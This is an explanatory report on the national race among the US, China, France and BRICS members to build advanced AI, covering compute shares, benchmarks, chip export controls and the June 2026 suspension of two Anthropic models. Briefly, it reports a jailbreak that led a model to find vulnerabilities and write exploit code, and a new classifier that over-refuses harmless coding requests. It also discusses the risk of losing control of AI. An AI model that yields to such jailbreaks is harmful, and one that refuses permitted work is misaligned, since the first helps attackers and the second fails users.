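# Competition among France, the BRICS countries and the United States to build advanced AI

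## The countries in the competition and how far apart they are

Companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but governments increasingly treat the work as a contest between countries. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are ahead, followed by Chinese companies. The strongest model from any other country belongs to Mistral, a French company. India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have their own programmes but are further behind. Governments take part by paying for data centres, backing national laboratories, restricting chip sales and deciding which foreigners may use their companies' models. The size of the lead depends a good deal on whether it is measured in chips, test scores or months.

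### Terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training process adjusts using text, code and images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so it can lose the label within months as stronger models appear. High costs keep the number of frontier developers small. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo from the University of Oxford and partner institutions, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion by then.

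Most of that money buys compute, the processing power developers use to train and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and researchers often measure it in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. Training a model takes a huge amount of compute regardless of how many people later use it, and running it takes more for every request. US chip export controls restrict the sale abroad of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

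An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters, sells access over the internet and can cut off that access. Open weights remove the risk of being cut off, but not every form of dependence. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. Running a downloaded model also requires expensive hardware. Mistral (2026) lists its open-weight Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up about a terabyte, more than a dozen H100s can hold in memory, and answering queries requires additional memory.

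Sovereign AI means models and compute that a country can use without another country's permission. Abecassis and colleagues describe the dilemma behind the case for it. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, worse terms of trade or a cut-off of service, while a state that holds back may fall behind economically and militarily. The memo argues for a joint project of mid-sized countries, so its writers have a reason to make both options look bad. Still, the dilemma explains why governments pay for national models that nobody expects to be the best in the world.

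Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Abecassis and colleagues report that many experts expect superhuman general AI within five to ten years, and call such forecasts highly uncertain. In July 2025 President Trump said he disliked the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" and wanted a new name, according to Firstpost's *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because* (2025). Since 2026 his administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may be referring to any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

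### BRICS

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The first four founded the group, and South Africa joined soon after. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates became members in 2024, and Indonesia followed in January 2025. BRICS has listed Saudi Arabia as a member, but the country has not clearly confirmed that it joined.

BRICS trains no model of its own and has no shared stock of chips, so the headlines that sometimes set it against the United States in AI are misleading. Its members also have very different relations with the United States. China is the main target of American chip controls, Russia has lost legal access to American chips, and the United Arab Emirates builds data centres with them. India deals with both the United States and China, and has a long-running border dispute with China. The members' combined compute is only slightly more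 than China's alone, and their best model is Chinese.

### Shares of computing power

By the most widely quoted figures, which Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These figures come from a count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and results of AI development. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the clusters counted, and China had 15%. The Oxford memo's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined.

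Those absolute numbers are far too low, at least for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a later estimate by the institute that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total near 2 million, more than eight times the figure in the Oxford chart. A cluster count includes only the sites that researchers can identify. The percentages could still be accurate if researchers missed the same fraction everywhere, but they probably miss more in China. The US Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

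In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer count of national shares, based on customs records and domestic chip production. It found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. The earlier count put China's share at 15%, but the difference doesn't show a decline because the methods differ. Both counts put the American share between 70% and 80%, which is the more reliable finding.

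Smuggling and foreign rental make China's share even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its estimates for China, though Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that there are the millions needed to close much of the gap. Chinese companies can also rent computing time in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow and Epoch AI does not count in its smuggling estimates. Chinese laboratories therefore have access to more compute than is located in China, but nobody has established how much more.

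A country's share of the world's AI compute also doesn't show how much its developers can use for training. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but some of it is in other countries. Epoch AI also finds that organisations other than the top laboratories use a lot of the world's AI compute, and much of the total isn't used for frontier models. The capacity of individual sites may be a better guide to who can train the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

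### Scores on a common test

Chips are an input to AI models. To compare the models themselves, many people use the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each making up a quarter of the weight. One test consists of business projects that span several simulated weeks and thousands of files. Another involves changing real open-source software, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

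The company revises the index often, and scores from different versions cannot be compared. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 before version 5 came out on 28 October 2026 and in the mid-twenties afterwards, although the model had not got worse. The table uses only version 5 scores.

| Country | Model (developer) | Index v5 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | closed |
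| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 46 | promised by 4 November 2026 |
| China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 32 | open |
| France | Mistral Large 4, high setting (Mistral) | 26 | open |
| India | Sarvam 105B (Sarvam) | no score | open |

The American and Chinese scores come from IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of the new version. The French score, from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, is on version 5.0.2, a minor revision that uses a newer release of one coding test, so a difference of a point or two means little. Sarvam 105B is one of the two largest models that an Indian company has trained from scratch. It scored 18 on an older version in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists no score for it on the current version.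 The table has no row for Russia or the Emirates. When Mistral Large 4 came out on 6 October, Artificial Analysis said France had the most intelligent model outside the United States and China, so any Russian or Emirati model it had tested ranked lower.

France ranks third, but far behind the first two countries. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, found the publicity around the launch of Mistral's new model more spectacular than the technology. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's lesser models, scores 36, ten points above Mistral's best. France's position also depends on a single release, since Mistral's strongest model outside the Large 4 family scores 5.

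China's distance from the United States is harder to judge, and respectable sources disagree. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), concluded that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points, or about a fifth, behind Opus 5.5. These comparisons were made some months apart and use different measures, but the choice of questions alone also matters a great deal. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index. The gap grew to 12 points on version 5, which bases 60% of the score on private questions or hidden answers and gives more weight to long practical tasks.

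The most likely explanation is that some developers had tuned their models, deliberately or not, to publicly available questions. Private questions are therefore better evidence of general ability, and they support the larger estimate of the gap. But the gap varies by test. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro answers 37% correctly and Opus 5.5 answers 68%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi scores 67%, higher than every American model.

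The index is biased in a way that affects the smaller competitors most, because it consists mainly of English text. Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately, so a laboratory that builds for speakers of Hindi or Arabic gets no credit for that in the index, though it may be the main reason its government pays for the work.

### Lag in months

Points on an index mean little to most people, so analysts often turn them into time: how long ago did the leaders have what the followers have now? One way is to look up the date on which a leading model first reached the follower's present score. Another uses the average speed of progress. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and the best score on it has lately risen by about 15 points a year. The conversion is then

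lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

With the frontier rising by 15 points a year, a model 5 points behind the leader is 12 × 5 ÷ 15 = 4 months behind. At 10 points a year, the same gap would be 6 months. This formula does not apply to the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is measured on a different scale.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about 4 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In one memo, Abecassis and colleagues give a lag of 3 months for some open models in certain capabilities and more than 6 months for released open models generally. These estimates are compatible if the lag varies by skill, as the test scores suggest. Four months is a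 long time in this field. GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but the longest lead Epoch AI found for any single model after that was a little over three months.

A lag also doesn't show whether the followers are catching up. If followers and leaders improve at the same speed, the lag stays at four months.

It also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before it sells access, so the lag between releases can overstate or understate the lag between laboratories. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for the most capable weights to stay private. If Beijing kept them private, the measured lag of open-weight models would jump even if no Chinese laboratory had slowed down. A follower may also keep its lag short through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of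 another to copy part of its ability. That lag could grow if the follower lost access to the leader's models.

The compute to run a model at scale is also missing, and it probably matters more each year, because current models do better when they use more computation on a task. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point gain is nearly twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times the chips, which is roughly the American advantage over China in the October 2026 count, the other would have to serve fewer users or serve them at lower settings.

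Revenue also affects the next round of models, because it helps pay for the computing clusters used to train them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

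## The United States: spending, chip controls and a policy of staying ahead

Since 2025 the US government has treated AI as a race that one country will win, and it wants to win. It has mainly tried to make it easier for American companies to build AI and to keep the best chips out of China. Other countries' national programmes are largely a response to these policies.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out this policy in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race". The introduction opens by stating the goal of "global dominance" in AI. The administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, so the United States has to win, as it won the space race.

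The administration doesn't defend this premise any further, and the comparison with the race to the Moon is weaker than it looks. That race had a finish line, but a country that has the largest AI ecosystem one year can lose that position later. In the introduction, the administration doesn't identify a point at which the United States would have won and could safely slow down.

Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety when the plan was released. The plan tries to limit regulation more through funding than through bans. It asks federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds, and to limit the funds if those rules could make the funding less effective. It also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations that began under Biden, in case they burden AI companies. The plan supports some safety work, including research on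 how to understand and control models, while the country competes to stay ahead.

Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, according to the online summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. The administration therefore wants faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The plan's web page lists an executive order on data-centre permits, issued the day the plan came out, and another on exports.

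The export policy aims to sell friendly countries the whole American package of chips, models, applications and standards. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes the administration's warning that failing to meet these countries' demand would be "an unforced error" that sent customers to America's rivals. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, later pursued a similar aim. To restrict adversaries, the plan proposes chips that can verify their own location, closer monitoring of sales and controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The United States needs to know where each chip ends up if it is to sell chips as widely as possible while denying them to China.

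### Private money

The government itself pays for little of the construction. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk publicly doubted that they had the money. Even this flagship American project drew on foreign capital, as its first investors included Japan's SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund.

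After their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet's new range was $195 billion to $205 billion.

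The total is about 35 times the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading chip cluster in 2028, but much of it pays for ordinary cloud services and for running models rather than training them.

### How the chip controls work

An office of the US Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

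TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The first controls covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data quickly with other chips.

BIS then considers the destination and who owns the buyer. China and Russia are on a list of arms-embargoed countries called Country Group D:5. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba faces the same restrictions as Alibaba. American law also covers chips made abroad if their production depends on American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but Nvidia still needs American permission to sell them to China.

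In the last step, BIS decides whether to grant a licence. It presumes approval for some destinations and denial for others, and judges applications for the rest case by case. In practice, the policy consists mostly of choosing which approach applies to each destination. Under the October 2023 rules, exports to the United Arab Emirates, China and Russia all needed a licence, but BIS presumed it would approve those to the Emirates and refuse those to China and Russia.

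### Changes from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later BIS replaced the test of connection speed with a limit on performance density, meaning performance relative to the size of the chip, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The new limit stopped buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

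In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing of chip exports to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 allies and partners, including France, that could still buy chips freely. No BRICS country was on the list. Many other countries could buy chips only up to a national cap. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept the controls on China and warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law.

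Trump then loosened the controls on China. He first let Nvidia sell the H20, a weakened chip, and in December 2025 announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the thinking behind such sales, which was that the United States would sell older chips and keep its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI* reports that he suggested China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips once they were two to four steps behind the best.

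The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are strict:

- The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders.
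- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own users to keep out prohibited parties.

The change covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. Chinese companies buying chips for data centres elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. The chips are therefore shipped from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

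### Renting chips abroad, and what Bessent said

The controls on sales did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there rented time to Chinese customers.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule restricting remote access to American chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s, a very small cluster for frontier training. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS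 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless an American company is the end user and the transaction is reported each month. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. BIS had also backed a bill to extend its authority, but it now maintains that the 2023 rules prohibited such rentals all along.

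The administration was also divided. Bessent pushed for the rule for months, but it was held back because Trump was courting Xi Jinping and some advisers were wary of commercial warfare, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. US officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has publicly proven them. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

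Bessent's quoted remarks in his CNBC interview on 20 November suggest that he did not announce a further ban on chip sales to China. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that, when asked about the H200, he said he "wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy". Some reports suggest that he did announce a further ban, and Rediff (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the United States "will restrict" sales of advanced chips to China. The most advanced chips remained off limits, and the H200 remained available under licence.

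### What reached China

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them, according to a House committee report described by WFTV. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. But that same month Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s to the ten companies with permission. The companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in hardware that passes through the United States.

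Some chips arrived later. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's Chinese sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending 25 October. Citing Reuters, it also reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. If the $2.4 billion had covered all 600,000, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales, or the count is too high.

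On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments altogether, without giving a reason.

If every chip was an H200 costing around $30,000, the quarter's sales came to about 80,000 chips. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than three times that, at 290,000 H100-equivalents. Huang had previously denied that such diversion was happening. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, he told senators on 3 December that people do smuggle computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not knowingly sold to customers it expected to divert them.

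The controls still seem to hurt Chinese companies. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China". He would have little reason to say so if smuggled and Chinese-made chips met China's needs.

### The case for a lead

Officials mostly justify staying ahead in AI on grounds of security and prosperity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that America's lead can be reversed and "has to be sustained", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). The security argument is that a rival with better AI could gain an advantage in weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks that the United States might not be able to undo.

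Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first, because he expects it to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He also thinks a large lead would help with safety, because developers will need time to make sure that systems far more capable than people remain under control. In a close race, a country that took that time would risk falling behind. With a lead of two years rather than two months, it could spend six months on safety and still be in front.

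The arithmetic is sound, but somebody has to be willing to use the lead for a pause. Little in current policy suggests that willingness. VOA reports that Trump has vowed to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A rival could also erase the lead overnight by copying a model's weights, a risk Aschenbrenner accepts and wants to address with much tighter security at the laboratories. The estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail run from about four to seven months, much closer to his two months than to his two years. A six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead.

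### The case that it provokes rivals

Huang has argued for years that banning chip sales gives Chinese manufacturers a protected home market. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but officials in Washington have had the same worry. Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after the 2022 controls, and officials hoped that allowing H200 sales would slow that work, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

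China had already set ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, so the controls made an existing aim more urgent. Beijing's response to the H200 also casts doubt on Huang's claim that sales keep China dependent on American technology. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing held most of them back. The earlier bans may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Either way, selling older chips no longer seems to create much dependence.

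Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry more about the talk of dominance. If a government believes that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, a rival's announcement that it intends to be first looks like a threat, whatever it plans to do with the technology, and the natural response is to speed up. The United States could then lose the race it started, or end up in a war because one side feared being overtaken. Both sides might also cut corners on safety and lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner wants a lead in order to prevent that loss of control.

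The case for American restraint depends largely on the judgement that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, a policy designed to keep the United States ahead risks prompting China to race. If China is already racing, restraint might give up part of the American lead without any benefit. Beijing's intentions are hard to judge from outside, and its public statements are weak evidence either way.

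For countries other than China, the problem is dependence on the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped India's chip purchases. The November 2026 rule required licenses for chip exports to Brazil and Indonesia, both BRICS members, because the US government thinks the chips might end up in China. Both rules strengthen the case for sovereign AI, even in countries that have good relations with the United States. The suspension of access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 showed that countries also depend on the United States for models.

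## The June 2026 suspension of access to Anthropic's strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Many politicians abroad concluded that their countries needed AI that the US government couldn't turn off. The episode gives them a reason to worry about access, but a narrower one than most of them expressed.

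### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026), the programme included about 200 organisations, among them the US government.

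The US government was already worried about these abilities. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that an earlier Mythos model had helped prompt an executive order on AI that month. The order asks companies to show models with advanced cyber abilities to the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, but compliance is voluntary.

The export order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

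The following Wednesday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France. He met Trump there, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order.

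On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The model had been available for about three of the first 22 days after its release.

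Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had worried the government. The classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

Anthropic said it had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the rest, including foreign partners. Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* on 6 July that Washington had kept its export restrictions on the model. Anthropic, however, said the restrictions had ended. If Anthropic is right, its foreign partners were still waiting for access even though no formal order prevented it.

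### Who lost access

News reports differ on whether the suspension affected only foreigners. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off "all non-US users", and Verdict made the same claim in its headline, *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

Every customer lost both models, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, says the company had to disable them "for all our customers". Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Reports that only foreigners lost access confuse the order, which was about foreign nationals, with what Anthropic did to comply. Verdict even quotes the company's statement that all customers were affected. Anthropic's other models, including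 Claude Opus 4.8, kept working for everyone.

### The stated reason

Lutnick's letter contained little explanation. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick pointed to possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. He didn't say what they might do with the models or why the danger had become urgent three days after the release.

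Anthropic believed the real reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If those results hold, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

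Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But the government gave little public justification for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

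Restricting access by nationality is also an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The order makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign spies, or if export law was the quickest tool available.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions behind the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other is a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

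In their letter of 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that letters like the department's don't need one.

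A more basic problem is that using an AI model may not count as exporting it. American rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but a Fable user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. In addition to its earlier advice on cloud computing, BIS had said that potential access to a technology is not a release. On this reading, the department had no power to restrict access by foreigners inside the United States.

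The government's best reply is probably that a rival with access could use distillation to copy part of the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the rules on releases inside the country exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can recover the source code from it with a lot of work.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling much less urgent.

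### Reactions abroad

The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports. The European Commission opened talks with Washington. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later referred to the episode in an essay.

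At the G7, President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models. Newsday (2026) reports that he urged Trump to share access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving trusted partners access. This access would have kept France dependent on American models, but on better terms.

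Indian officials and executives also wanted both independence and better access. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least for clear rules based on agreements such as Pax Silica. India had joined that American-led group in February, and Britain was also a member, but the suspension applied to both countries.

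In China the most visible reaction was on the stock market. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% on 15 June before losing some of that gain, according to Quartz (2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the open-weight GLM models and was about to release a new one, so the order may not explain the whole rise.

Developers in the United Arab Emirates lost access to the two models like everyone else, but the main Gulf decisions that summer had other causes. In July Washington made it much easier for the Emirates to buy American chips, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) links the change to stalled investments and the war with Iran. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, also put more money into a Paris data centre anchored by Mistral. That may reflect a wish for alternatives to American and Chinese AI, but it isn't evidence that MGX was responding to the suspension.

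### Plans that came first, and decisions that followed

The largest sums in the coverage were for plans already under way. The European Commission had published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years and calls for €422 billion of investment over a decade, the financing for which is not settled. Many reactions mentioned Mistral's reported talks to raise $3.5 billion, but nobody has shown that the suspension prompted them.

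Outlook Business reports that the Indian government chose 12 model builders for support earlier in the year, before the ban, under a programme that dates from 2024. It also reports that Sarvam, one of the 12, was already in advanced talks to raise about $300 million. Business Today (2026) nonetheless presented the government's support as part of the response to the ban.

The decisions that did cite the episode were smaller or vaguer. Macron gave no figure for what he promised. The Indian government reportedly asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to identify gaps in the country's AI strategy, but Free Press Journal attributes this to a single unnamed source in another newspaper. No legislation or coordinated policy supported Indian industry's proposals for a national fund and wider use of open-source AI.

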